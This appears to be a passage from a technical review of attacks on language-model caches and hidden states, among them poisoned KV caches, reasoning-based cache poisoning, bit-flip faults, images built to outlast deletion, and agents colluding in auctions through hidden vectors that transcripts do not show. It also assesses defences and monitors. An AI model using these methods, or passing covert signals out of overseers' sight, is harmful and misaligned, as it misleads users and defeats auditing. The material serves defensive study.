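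Removing entries from the cache is a weaker defence. The attack still succeeded 79% of the time after two existing defences, RobustKV and CachePrune, deleted half of the entries. It succeeded 97% of the time on average against methods that compress caches to save memory. These methods are designed to keep the entries that most influence the output, which include the contaminated ones.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend refusing to reuse a cache if recomputation shows that it deviates too far from the fresh values, but they didn't test this. One simple measure would be

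$$\frac{\lVert \mathcal{C}_{\text{stored}} - \mathcal{C}_{\text{fresh}} \rVert}{\lVert \mathcal{C}_{\text{fresh}} \rVert},$$

calculated on a sample of tokens. Choosing the threshold would be difficult. Their own measurements suggest that harmless changes of context already alter keys by about half, and a change of 20% can affect the output. A limit of 20% would therefore reject most honest reuse, while a limit high enough to allow it might also allow an attack. The defence would work only if contaminated caches deviate noticeably more than ordinary ones, and the study doesn't report a separate figure for them.

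### R²ECAP: discarded reasoning in a retained cache

Some systems reuse their own earlier reasoning as well as documents. In log-augmented generation, a system stores the final response to a question along with its key-value cache, and supplies that cache to the model when a similar question arrives. The system discards the reasoning that came before the response, but the model computed the response's keys and values with that reasoning in its context, so the stored cache still depends on the discarded reasoning.

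In R²ECAP, the attacker steers a conversation so that the assistant first reasons to a false conclusion and then writes a harmless-looking response. At the shop, the assistant might reason at length from an invented supplier rule and then write only that customers can't return opened laptops. The system would discard the reasoning and keep the response with its cache.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on three models with science questions from GPQA and programming tasks from MBPP and BigCodeBench. The attack succeeded on a science question if the model chose a specific wrong option, and on a programming task if the model wrote code that ran but had a specific fault, such as sorting in the wrong order. In one test, the later user asked exactly the question the attacker had prepared for. In the other, the later user asked a related question, and the system retrieved the three closest entries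 from its store.

| Model | GPQA, same question | MBPP, same | BigCodeBench, same | GPQA, related question | MBPP, related | BigCodeBench, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 73% | 57% | 61% | 24% | 44% | 28% |
| GLM-4 9B | 79% | 71% | 77% | 22% | 46% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 40% | 67% | 20% | 37% | 22% |

The GPQA results for related questions are weak evidence of an attack. Each question has four options, so a model guessing at random would pick the attacker's option 25% of the time, and none of the three models exceeded that. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes choose this option even without a poisoned cache. They grouped the GPQA questions by a shared word such as "quantum", so the questions in a group often had little else in common. The programming results are more convincing because a model would rarely sort backwards by chance, but the best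 figure, 46%, comes from only 54 test tasks and has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

The test with related questions also favored the attacker because the store, as described, contained only poisoned entries, so no clean entries competed for the three places. Zhu and colleagues had put the poisoned entries there themselves. They checked separately whether chatting with a model could produce suitable pairs of reasoning and response. Within 20 calls to the model, chatting produced them in 91% of trials that needed two rounds of responses and 27% of trials that needed three.

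R²ECAP needs less access than HijackKV because the attacker uses only the chat interface and natural language. Preparing an attack took about 10 seconds, compared with 800 for HijackKV. R²ECAP also did better in eight of nine comparisons on the same question, where HijackKV succeeded in 2% to 68% of cases, far below its original results. Zhu and colleagues gave HijackKV a limited search budget and used harder tasks, so its 94% shouldn't serve as an estimate for other settings.

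### Isolating the effect of the discarded text

The retained response in R²ECAP still states the wrong answer, so a later user might get that answer simply because the model reads it, not because of the discarded reasoning. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues compared the conditioned and plain caches of the same response text. The attack was more successful with the conditioned cache on every model and dataset, with the widest gaps on the programming tasks. The visible text accounts for part of the attack's success, and the residual from the discarded reasoning adds to it.

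A second experiment removed the wrong answer from the visible text altogether. Zhu and colleagues wrote 96 pairs of earlier texts for Qwen2.5 7B. The two texts in a pair were the same length and differed only in the answer they named, $t_0$ or $t_1$. The passage that followed them was identical and named neither. After discarding the earlier texts, Zhu and colleagues applied the difference each had made to the passage's cache and measured the model's preference between the two answers:

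$$m_i = \log P(t_1) - \log P(t_0),$$

where $i$ is 0 or 1, depending on which answer the discarded text had named. If the cache carried nothing about that answer, $m_1 - m_0$ would be about as likely to be negative as positive. It was positive in 83 of the 96 pairs, with an average of 0.68. Since $e^{0.68}$ is about 2, the discarded text roughly doubled the odds in favour of the answer it had named.

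This rules out the possibility that a conditioned cache only makes the model less accurate in general. That would cause more mistakes, but they wouldn't depend on one changed word in a text the model can no longer access. The experiment measured which of two given answers the model favoured, so it doesn't show how often the model would have written that answer without being given the options. The effect was in the expected direction in all 16 pairs about whether one statement follows from another, but in only 11 of the 16 pairs that asked the model to look up a fact.

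### Screening the text behind a cache

Zhu and colleagues' design sends the text of each response to a safety filter before storing it. They tried a popular classifier built to detect malicious instructions, and it flagged 1% of the poisoned responses. The low rate is unsurprising because a response such as "customers cannot return opened laptops" contains no instruction. A filter that checked facts or ran the generated code against tests might have caught many more.

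Zhu and colleagues propose screening everything that contributed to the cache, including the user's prompt and the discarded reasoning. They didn't test this, and note that it would add overhead to moderation. The filter's input would at least include the misleading argument. Screening might work better against HijackKV, because its prepared text often won't read like normal language. Zhang and colleagues tested defences that act on the cache, but report no filter on the attacker's own request.

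Screening also determines what an auditor can find later. If the system logs the reasoning before discarding it, the auditor can find only an unlinked record, and otherwise there is no record to find.

### Tampering with cache memory directly

An intruder who can write to the cache can change it directly rather than through text. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) describe History Swapping, an attack in which the intruder overwrites part of a conversation's cache with a cache from another topic. They started four Qwen 3 models on an explanation of espresso and swapped in a cache about the life of a star. The topic changed in 64 of 324 runs, and in all 64 the swap overwrote every layer. Judging by the experiment's design, about 108 runs overwrote every layer, so complete overwriting succeeded about 59% of the time.

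An attacker without write access to a cache can still change it by inducing hardware faults. Rowhammer, the best-known method, flips bits by repeatedly activating neighbouring rows of memory. *CacheTrap* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly 100% success on five open models from flipping a single well-chosen bit, without changing the prompt or the model's weights. The attacker has to know the model's architecture and flip the right bit while the request is running. A prompt log would not record the attack because no part of it is text.

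A bit flip in a shared prefix block could affect many users. Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated such flips in vLLM and found that 13 of the 16 bit positions in a stored number gave fluent but altered output. In their later experiments, a flip in one bit position made wrong about 0.3% of previously correct answers to trivia questions and 3.8% on a harder multiple-choice test. The attacker can't choose which answers go wrong or what they become. Nobody has yet shown a physical flip in a long-lived shared block, and vLLM's maintainers declined a proposed patch because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

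The patch would have used a checksum to protect against flips. A checksum is a short code that the system computes from a block when storing it and checks before each use. It caught all 120 simulated flips with no false alarms. It wouldn't catch HijackKV or R²ECAP, because in those attacks the system computes the contaminated numbers itself and the checksum matches them. Detecting that contamination requires a record of where the cache came from.

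### Keeping users' caches apart

Both text-based attacks work only if one user's cache is reused for another user. By default, vLLM allows this, and requests from all customers can match the same blocks unless the operator sets a cache salt. The salt is part of the extra information $e$ in the block identifier, so requests with different salts never match. Yamamoto and Matsuura confirm that the salt was still optional in version 0.29.0, and that an operator can use it to limit sharing to one user or a chosen group.

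Sharing a cache between users is much less dangerous with vLLM's own prefix cache than with a position-independent one. An operator who adds position-independent reuse to a system like vLLM should check whether the added cache also keeps users' entries separate.

Completely separating users' caches slows responses, because each user's first request has to compute everything again. The slowdown depends on what the cache mostly holds. In traces from one cloud provider that Yamamoto and Matsuura cite, most cache hits came from fixed system prompts, which the operator writes. In a similar trace, 99% of cached blocks were last reused within 97 seconds, although blocks of system prompts stayed in use for up to 20 hours. If the shop's traffic is similar, the shop could stop sharing caches of customers' own text without losing much speed.

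The shop could go further by computing each policy's cache in advance, from that policy alone, and preventing customers' requests from adding anything to the shared store. Each cache would then depend only on the policy's text, the model and the settings, so an auditor could recompute it. But caches computed separately don't capture how the passages relate to one another, so the system would still have to recompute some tokens to keep its answers accurate.

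As with a semantic cache, keeping users' caches separate would not prevent an attack through a planted page. If the retriever placed the page ahead of the returns policy in an honest customer's prompt, the policy's cache could carry the page's influence into that customer's later requests. Neither study tested this version of the attack, but it follows from how conditioned caches form.

A company that uses a hosted model can't inspect the cache. Zhang and colleagues list Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the providers that reuse keys and values across requests, but they experimented only on models they ran themselves, not on production services. Before publishing, they sent their findings to the founders of a start-up that sells position-independent caching. To find out whether these attacks apply, a customer can ask the host whether a cache match requires identical preceding text and whether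 one customer's requests can match entries cached from another's.

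## States passed on without their text: compacted conversations and handoffs between agents

Separate caches don't protect a customer when the contaminated states come from earlier in that customer's own chat. Suppose a customer pastes a photo of a laptop from a seller's listing and asks which model it is. The assistant answers, the chat moves on to chargers and delivery times, and the system deletes the photo to save memory. When the customer later asks which laptop to buy, the assistant recommends the seller's brand. The model could still attend to the photo when it computed the stored keys and values for the replies about chargers and delivery, so they may carry the photo's influence after it is deleted.

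Prompt logs have a similar gap when several agents share a job and one passes another a list of numbers instead of a written message. In both cases, the pipeline passes on a state without the text or image that produced it.

### Deleting an input but keeping its effects

Cache eviction deletes the stored keys and values of selected tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. A sliding window, for example, keeps only the most recent tokens. Some systems drop only the tokens that represent an image, because one image can take up as much room as a page of text.

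In compaction, the model writes a summary of the conversation, the system deletes what the summary covers, and the chat continues from there. In the text-only version, the model then rereads the summary and computes new keys and values for it. Cache-retaining compaction instead keeps the keys and values that the model computed while writing the summary, when it could still attend to the whole conversation.

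Designers keep the old keys and values mainly to save computation. Penaloza, Malenfant and colleagues (2026), in *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, work out the cost of recomputing them. If the system has room for $B$ tokens and keeps $r$ of them at each compaction, it has to compact again after every $B - r$ new tokens. Over a run of $N$ tokens, the model therefore reprocesses about

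$$\frac{N\,r}{B - r}$$

tokens. With $N = 32{,}000$ and $B = 8{,}000$, keeping 4,000 tokens each time means reprocessing 32,000, and keeping 7,000 means reprocessing 224,000. On two sets of text-based games, carrying the cache forward made training 1.2 to 11.3 times faster.

Keeping the cache can also improve accuracy. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks, summarise each block and then delete the original. One model solved 66.1% of a set of competition mathematics problems when it kept each summary's cache, but 50.8% when the experimenters recomputed the cache from the same summary text. The last part of the model's training used retained caches, so its unfamiliarity with recomputed ones may explain part of the drop. Penaloza and colleagues trained models both ways and mostly found no such loss. On a standard test of 500 software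 bugs, their best-documented runs fixed 52.7% with a retained cache and 53.4% with recomputation, though the two runs also used different rules for what to delete.

The cached numbers kept with a summary can hold details that its text leaves out. Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into a block of reasoning and trained a small network to read the digits from the cache of the block's summary. The summary's text had nothing to do with the passcode, yet the network got 65% to 71% of the digits right, compared with 10% by chance. It still got 23% to 27% right from the cache of the next summary, which the model wrote after the system had deleted the block. It did no better than chance with the cache of a summary that came before the passcode.

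Penaloza and colleagues tested whether a model could use such leftovers. They told a model the name of a fruit, had it write out a series of numbers, and then deleted the turn that named the fruit. After training, the model could name the fruit every time if it had written enough numbers, but it was unreliable with only 16 or 32 tokens.

Cache-retaining compaction may still be rare in commercial systems. Kontonis and colleagues knew of no production framework that natively supports the changing attention masks their method needs. Both groups had to modify open-source serving software.

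### An image built to outlast its deletion

If an assistant accepts images, an attacker can influence it through a photo's pixels as well as through text. The attacker can change pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, which gives much finer control than choosing words does. Visual Memory Injection, an earlier attack by Schlarmann and Hein, used such changes to plant a delayed effect. The model describes the altered photo correctly and answers unrelated questions normally, but gives the attacker's answer when the user later asks a particular question.

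In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) tested whether deleting an altered photo stops the attack. They used the open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with 20 photos of landmarks and 20 everyday photos. They altered the landmark photos to make the model recommend GameStop shares or an invented political party, and the everyday photos to make it recommend an Apple car or a Motorola phone. No pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave the chosen recommendation when asked the right question and hadn't mentioned it earlier.

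The original attack's success rate fell to 0% once the model lost access to the photo. Removing an untrusted image therefore stops an attacker who hasn't planned for its removal. Dobre and colleagues then designed images to work after removal, an attack they call Persistent Visual Memory Injection (P-VMI), and tested them in four removal settings.

| When the model loses the photo | What it can still attend to at the final question | Success |
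|---|---|---|
| At the final question | All the text | About 80–90% for shares and party, 40–60% for car and phone |
| After its first answer | All the text | About the same |
| After it has written a summary | The system prompt, the summary and later turns | 89% (shares and party only) |
| After its first answer, with a summary later | The system prompt, the summary and later turns | 70% (shares and party only) |

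In the last setting, the model sees the photo only while answering a question such as "Where is this place?", not while writing the summary. The system then deletes everything before the summary, including that exchange, and the attack still succeeds in most conversations. Dobre and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if the summary named the recommended product or party, so the summaries in successful attacks did not reveal it by name.

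Either the photos or the targets could explain the gap between the two pairs of targets, because each kind of photo was used with its own targets. The two compaction figures also favour the attacker, because they count whichever of three versions of each image worked best at each conversation length. Choosing one version for all lengths lowers them only to 85% and 68%, but an attacker who had prepared a single version might do considerably worse. In a separate test with the share recommendation, the best version of each image still worked after 100 turns for 85% of images, but the average over all versions was 42%.

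The attack succeeds less often as a conversation grows. In the setting where the summary could draw on the photo, the success rate fell from 96% right after compaction to 78% four turns later. In conversations without compaction, preparing the attack with longer practice conversations slowed the decline. Some attacks also damaged other replies, which might alert a user. Counting only conversations in which the summary and every reply remained usable, the success rates in the two compaction settings were 64% and 57%.

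The attack also worked on Gemma 4 12B, succeeding more than 90% of the time after up to three intervening turns and 73% of the time after six. In 40 of that model's 48 layers, a token can attend only to the 1,024 tokens before it, so by the final question most layers could not attend directly to the photo anyway.

Dobre and colleagues needed full access to the model to prepare the images. An attacker has that access if the shop runs a model with public weights. The risk for closed models is unknown because the study didn't test whether an image prepared on one model works on another. The researchers also got a persistent effect by adjusting the numbers that represent a passage's tokens, but those numbers don't correspond to real words, so the study didn't produce text that someone could plant on a page.

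### Swapping the caches

The photo might have influenced the model through the wording of its earlier replies instead of through the cache. To separate these explanations, Dobre and colleagues saved a conversation that the model had held with an altered photo, then ran the same text with the clean photo, which gave them two caches for the same words. They split each cache into the first exchange and the later turns, combined the parts in different ways, and asked the final question with the photo hidden. They repeated the test on the text of a conversation held with the clean photo.

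| Text came from a chat with | Cache of first exchange | Cache of later turns | Image built for removal at the final question | Image built for removal after the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered photo | Altered | Altered | 100% | 100% |
| Altered photo | Altered | Clean | 7% | 76% |
| Altered photo | Clean | Altered | 20% | 0% |
| Altered photo | Clean | Clean | 0% | 0% |
| Clean photo | Altered | Altered | 57% | 92% |
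| Clean photo | Clean | Clean | 0% | 0% |

The first row is 100% by design, since the test used only cases where the attack had worked. With an entirely clean cache, the model never gave the attacker's answer, even when the text came from an attacked conversation. With an altered cache, it often gave that answer on text from a conversation nobody had attacked. For images built for early removal, the cache of one short exchange about a landmark was enough to produce the attacker's answer in 76% of cases.

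A text-only log is compatible with both caches, so it is not a sufficient record. It is easier to repair than a log of caches shared between customers, because everything that shaped the state belongs to the same conversation. The operator can recompute the state if it keeps the original image file and records when the system removed the image from the model's view. A thumbnail or recompressed copy might lack the small changes that matter. Even with the original file, the record is unreadable to an auditor because the photo looks ordinary.

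Dobre and colleagues also looked for a trace of the attack in the hidden states. For each conversation $c$, they took the hidden state just before the model's reply to the final question, once with the altered photo and once with the clean one, and subtracted the second from the first. Averaging these differences over other images gave a direction $\hat d$, and each conversation's score was

$$s_c = \big(a_c^{\text{altered}} - a_c^{\text{clean}}\big) \cdot \hat d.$$

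The score predicted which attacks would succeed, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.90 to 0.95 in conversations longer than 2,800 tokens. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance. An operator couldn't use this score directly as an alarm, because calculating it requires the clean version of the attacker's photo, and the test compared successful attacks with failed ones, not attacks with ordinary traffic.

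The more practical defence is to recompute the cache from the remaining text whenever the system deletes something. The swap test suggests that this would remove the photo's influence, although Dobre and colleagues didn't test recomputing after compaction. An operator could save compute by recomputing only when the deleted material came from an outsider. Recomputing wouldn't remove a false statement written into the summary, which is the problem Pulipaka and colleagues found with stored memories.

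### Agents that pass vectors instead of messages

In a team of agents, one might read suppliers' pages while another writes replies to customers. They normally exchange text, which an operator can log. Latent communication replaces that text with numbers from inside the sending model. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) lists several forms. CIPHER sends a weighted average of the vocabulary's embeddings, Interlat sends hidden states from the last layer, and LatentMAS sends the key-value cache from every layer.

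Passing hidden states between agents is appealing because they can represent options and doubts that the sender's text omits. The agents also don't have to write or read messages. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) cites comparisons in which LatentMAS ran three to seven times faster and used roughly 50% to 80% fewer tokens than teams that communicated in text.

Their own study examines a simpler handoff, which passes one vector. The sender's hidden state at its last token, $h_s$, goes through a transformation that makes it fit the receiver's input, giving a vector $\ell_s$. The system then inserts this vector among the receiver's input embeddings:

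$$E_{\text{recv}} = [\,E(x_{\text{recv}});\ \ell_s;\ E(x_a)\,].$$

Here $E$ turns tokens into embeddings, $x_{\text{recv}}$ is the receiver's prompt, $x_a$ is the text of an action it might take, and the semicolons join the pieces in order. The receiver calculates how likely each possible action is. A text log contains the prompt and the chosen action but not $\ell_s$.

### A secret code in an auction

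Kaur and colleagues tested the risk in simulated auctions, where the highest bidder wins and some agents are instructed to keep prices down together. In the attack, the researchers replaced the sender's real vector with a fixed one, prepared in advance to make the lowest bid more likely. They told the receiver in its prompt that a private state would follow and that it should infer the strategic intent. The agents had therefore been set up to collude and didn't invent the code themselves.

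Compared with independent bidding, revenue fell by 11 to 12 credits with three of the four models tested, and the colluding agents' share of bids within five credits of the starting price rose by 56 to 63 percentage points. With the fourth model, Vicuna 7B, revenue barely changed and that share rose by 17 points. The independent bidders were not instructed to suppress bids, so these differences include the effect of that instruction as well as the effect of the vector.

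An auditor with the public transcript could see every bid and might notice that certain agents kept bidding low. The auditor could also read the agents' plan when they colluded in text, but when they used the vector, the transcript contained no message and nothing to show whether the low bids came from a secret signal or from caution. Kaur and colleagues didn't measure how well an auditor could detect collusion from the transcript alone.

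In their remedy, the platform saves each vector with an identifier that links it to the bid that followed, and records whether it delivered the vector. A monitor then measures how unusual the vector is compared with ordinary ones and how much it changed the receiver's choice. It also checks whether a separate network trained on ordinary vectors finds unfamiliar features in it.

For the check on the receiver's choice, the monitor compares the bid probabilities $p$ with the probabilities $q$ from a matched run, preferably one in which the platform blocked the vector:

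$$S_2 = \max\!\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}_q[a] - \mathbb{E}_p[a]\big) + 5\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The first part is the fall in the average bid. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows with any change in the probabilities, even one that leaves the average unchanged. Suppose an agent can bid 100 or 120 credits and chooses 100 with a probability of 20% without the vector and 90% with it. The average bid falls from 116 to 102, a drop of 14. The divergence is about 1.15, so the score is roughly 19.7.

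The combined monitor had an average AUC of 0.993 when both agents used the same model family and 0.854 when they used different ones. These averages combine collusion in plain text with collusion by vector, so they don't show how well the monitor detects a hidden vector. A smaller test, in auctions with 25 to 100 bidders, covered only collusion by vector, and the combined monitor scored 0.917 to 1.000. The comparison with a matched run scored 1.000 by itself in every auction size. The checks for unusual vectors and unfamiliar features each scored only 0.500 to 0.667.

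Reading the vector alone was little better than guessing in that test. This may be partly because the platform recorded the sender's vector even when it blocked delivery, which would make blocked and delivered vectors hard to tell apart. To use the successful check, a platform would have to rerun the same decision without the vector for every handoff it wanted to check. The samples were also tiny, with two to twelve groups of four cases in each setting.

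Kaur and colleagues trained the monitor only on ordinary vectors so that it could catch codes nobody had seen before. The code they tested was therefore new to the monitor, but they tested only one. An attacker who knew about the monitor might design a code that resembles ordinary vectors. In the strict version of the monitor, a vector that passes the first check never triggers an alert, however much it changes the bid.

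They also tested ways to stop the collusion. In the table, a neutral rerun means the platform either reruns a colluding sender with a harmless prompt or gives the receiver the vector from such a run. Recovery measures how far the receivers' bid probabilities returned to those of matched neutral runs.

| Intervention | Fall in low bids | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the colluding agents to act independently | 2.0 points | 12.4% |
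| The same kind of instruction to every agent | 29.5 points | 2.9% |
| Neutral reruns for a quarter of the colluders, instructions for the rest | 16.2 points | 34.7% |
| Neutral reruns for half | 28.3 points | 70.1% |
| Neutral reruns for three quarters | 39.0 points | 93.0% |
| Neutral reruns for all | 47.3 points | 100% |

Kaur and colleagues point out that the 100% in the last row is automatic, because recovery is measured against those same reruns. In the more informative rows for instructions, a general instruction prevented many low bids but left the bid probabilities almost as far from neutral as before. A platform that measured only low bids would have greatly overestimated how well the instruction worked.

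### Checking a cache before another agent uses it

An agent that hands over its whole cache can also send a readable message, but the message may not match the cache. In *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026), each specialist agent on a team sends a coordinator a short written statement and its full cache. On 65 problems that required combining facts from several specialists, the team got 22 exactly right with caches and 15 with text alone, a difference too small to be conclusive.

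An intruder who altered a specialist's cache could leave the written statement untouched, so a checker that read only the statements missed the change. Filters that looked for unusually large numbers in the cache also failed once the intruder kept them within the normal range. An intruder with full access to the model could use such an attack to cut exact answers from 32% to 8% without detection.

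Brito and Baquero had more success with a keyed checksum, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce, covering the cache, the statement and the sender's identity. The coordinator accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) instead marks the cache's numbers with a faint keyed pattern that tampering disturbs. Its detector recognised the pattern in all 1,500 marked handoffs, with no false positives. In other tests, it identified all 17 layers that an intruder had changed and rejected 99.8% of caches replayed from an earlier query.

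Both methods show whether a cache changed after the sender finished it. Like the checksums for vLLM's cache blocks, they would not detect contamination in a cache that an honest agent computed after reading a planted page. The attacks in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (2026), by contrast, required privileged access to the agents' internal states. Some left detectable traces in the size of the numbers in those states or in particular layers.

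### Where agents use latent handoffs

Latent handoffs appear to be mostly a research technique so far. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys work available up to July 15, 2026 and compares 18 methods, but gives no figures for commercial use. Passing hidden states requires access to both models' internals, which customers of ordinary hosted services don't have. The models also have to be compatible. *Agent Primitives* (2026), for instance, limited its experiments to agents running the same model. Liu recommends text when agents belong to different organisations or when people need to oversee the exchange.

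Systems that reuse a cache only to save computation are a separate category in Liu's survey, and their popularity is weak evidence of how many agents exchange vectors as messages. An operator running several copies of one open model could adopt latent handoffs without outside help, and might do so for speed alone.

### When there is no text to recompute from

In a compacted chat, the operator can always discard the retained cache and have the model reread the remaining text, though this takes time and may reduce accuracy. A latent handoff may have no text to reread. LatentMAS, for example, passes on the results of reasoning that the model did in hidden states, without producing any text.

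If the log has the sending agent's inputs, model version and settings, the operator could rerun the agent to reproduce the handoff for an auditor. But if a planted page was among the inputs, the rerun would reproduce the page's influence too. To get a clean version, someone would first have to identify which input to remove.

Another option is to require the sender to write its message in words. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, Brito and Baquero replaced caches that failed the checksum with the specialists' written statements, and the team got 46% exactly right, compared with 47% before the attack. Using text throughout may reduce accuracy more, since a team that did so solved 15 of Brito and Baquero's 65 split-fact problems instead of 22.

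## Monitors that read the model's internal states

When the operator has no text to replay, it can examine the intermediate states directly. Dobre and colleagues did this with a direction for altered photos, and Kaur and colleagues did it by checking vectors passed between agents. In an ordinary retrieval pipeline, a monitor reads the generator's hidden states or attention weights during a request and raises an alert if they resemble those of known attacks. This adds little computation because the model already produces these values.

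In principle, such a monitor could react to a contaminated cache as well as to a planted passage, because both change the internal states it reads. But the two main detectors for poisoned retrieval, RevPRAG and D-SCAN, were built and tested on passages planted in the prompt, which a full prompt log would also contain.

### A linear probe

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It takes a hidden state $h$, often the one at the last token before the answer, and computes

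$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The list $w$ has one weight for each number in $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. In a toy probe with $w = (1.5, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$, a poisoned request with hidden state $(2, -1)$ scores $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, and a clean request with hidden state $(0.5, 1)$ scores $\sigma(0.25) \approx 0.56$.

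To find $w$ and $b$, a developer collects hidden states from $N$ requests, labels each one $y = 1$ if it was poisoned and $y = 0$ if it was clean, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log s_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - s_i)\,\big],$$

where $s_i$ is the score of request $i$. The loss is large when a clean request scores high or a poisoned one scores low. The language model itself doesn't change.

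The developer also has to choose a threshold above which a score triggers an alert. At 0.5, the toy probe would flag both requests, while at 0.7 it would flag only the poisoned one. A common method, which needs no examples of attacks, is to score 10,000 ordinary requests and set the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. This gives a 1% false-alarm rate as long as later traffic resembles the sample.

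### RevPRAG: telling poisoned answers from correct ones

*RevPRAG*, first posted in 2024, reads the activations of the last input token at every layer, before the model writes anything. Instead of a linear probe, it uses a neural network that turns these activations into a short vector. Training uses three cases at a time, two of the same kind ($x_a$ and $x_p$) and one of the other ($x_n$), and minimises

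$$\max\big(\text{Dist}(x_a, x_p) - \text{Dist}(x_a, x_n) + \text{margin},\ 0\big).$$

This moves vectors of the same kind closer together and vectors of different kinds further apart. The detector gives each new request the label of the closest of 100 labelled examples.

Across five models and three question sets, RevPRAG caught 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of correct ones. It still caught at least 97% when only one of the five retrieved passages was poisoned. The models ranged from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 13B and are old by 2026 standards.

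The choice of cases probably made the task easier. Every clean case had accurate passages and a correct answer, while every poisoned case had planted text and the attacker's answer. Neither group included failed attacks or ordinary mistakes. A detector could therefore have scored well just by recognising when the model was about to give a wrong answer. In the shop, where the assistant wrongly answers "no" 2% of the time without an attack, such a detector would flag many innocent requests.

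### D-SCAN: attention that collapses onto the planted text

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, measured how the generator distributes its attention among the retrieved documents as it writes. For document $D_k$, with $L_k$ tokens, they add up the attention that all the answer's tokens give to it and divide by its length:

$$a_k = \frac{1}{L_k}\sum_{j \in D_k}\sum_{t}\alpha_{t,j}.$$

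Here $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the attention weight from answer token $t$ to document token $j$. Dividing each document's result by the total for all $K$ documents gives shares $\hat w_k$ that sum to one. The entropy of those shares is

$$H_{\text{doc}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat w_k \log \hat w_k.$$

If five documents each get a fifth of the attention, the entropy is $\log 5$, or 1.61. If two planted documents get 40% each and three genuine ones share the remaining 20%, it falls to about 1.27. Ren and colleagues call this concentration on the planted documents attention collapse.

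They also found that, when misled, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own words a higher average probability and its answers varied less across repeats of the same request. An auditor who looked for hesitant or inconsistent answers would therefore tend to miss these attacks.

Their detector, D-SCAN, is a linear classifier that uses the entropy, variance and density of attention, measured per document and per token. They tested it on questions from 2Wiki, HotpotQA and Musique, with five Wikipedia passages per question. In half the cases, they replaced two of the passages with poisoned texts made using Zou and colleagues' method. The generator answered each question ten times. Each cell in the table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance), then the $F_1$ score.

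| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten answers per question | 0.93 / 0.86 | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.91 / 0.84 |
| D-SCAN, one answer per question | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.88 / 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, asked directly without training | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| ReDeep | 0.84 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.71 | 0.77 / 0.72 |
| RevPRAG | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.74 / 0.78 |
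| HaloScope | 0.66 / 0.62 | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.81 / 0.69 |

RevPRAG did much worse here than in its own tests, perhaps because this test didn't limit the poisoned cases to successful attacks. A live system normally writes one answer, so the second row is the more realistic one for D-SCAN. On that basis, D-SCAN had a slightly higher AUC than Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, but a lower $F_1$ on all three collections. This is weak evidence that attention reveals much that a reader of the text couldn't find. (Three other language models did worse, and Llama 3.1 8B was barely better than chance.)

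Ren and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, but the $F_1$ score limits what it could have been. When half the cases are poisoned, a detector that catches a share $t$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the clean ones has

$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{1 + t + f}.$$

D-SCAN's best $F_1$, 0.858, would fit a detector that catches 80% of poisoned cases with 6.5% false alarms, or 90% with about 20%.

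D-SCAN also detected attacks that failed to produce the attacker's answer, though it did better on those that succeeded. Ren and colleagues present these results only in a chart. Detecting failed attacks is useful because a planted page that fails on one question might succeed on another, and an operator who gets an early warning can remove it.

The choice of questions may have made the signal clearer. All three collections require the model to combine facts from several documents, so its attention should be spread out when nothing is wrong. In the shop, one sentence answers the laptop question, so a model that works properly might concentrate its attention on the returns policy. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) proposes a filter that removes the passage with the most attention, and repeats this until the variance falls below a limit or it has removed a set share of the passages. In the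 shop, this filter could wrongly remove the returns policy first.

### Whether the monitor detects the attack or its effect

A detector may respond to the presence of an attack or to its influence on the answer. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) separated the two by testing five methods on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each of two models. The attacks were instructions hidden in documents, and the models followed only some of them.

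Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention moves away from the trusted instruction. On Qwen3.6 35B, its AUC was 0.95 for attacks that succeeded and 0.69 for those that failed. PIShield, a linear classifier trained to tell clean prompts from injected ones, had the opposite pattern, with an AUC of 0.64 for successful attacks and 0.90 for failed ones. Both patterns also appeared on Gemma 4 26B.

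Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and so easier to reject, while a subtler one leaves a weaker trace but has more effect. They caution that differences in wording, length or type of attack could also explain the results, and that they had to adapt some methods to fit a common format. They also cite a consistent result from *BASIS* (2026). A probe trained to detect injections did so perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, but reached only 0.707 when used to rank attacks by whether they succeeded. A probe trained on success itself reached 0.953.

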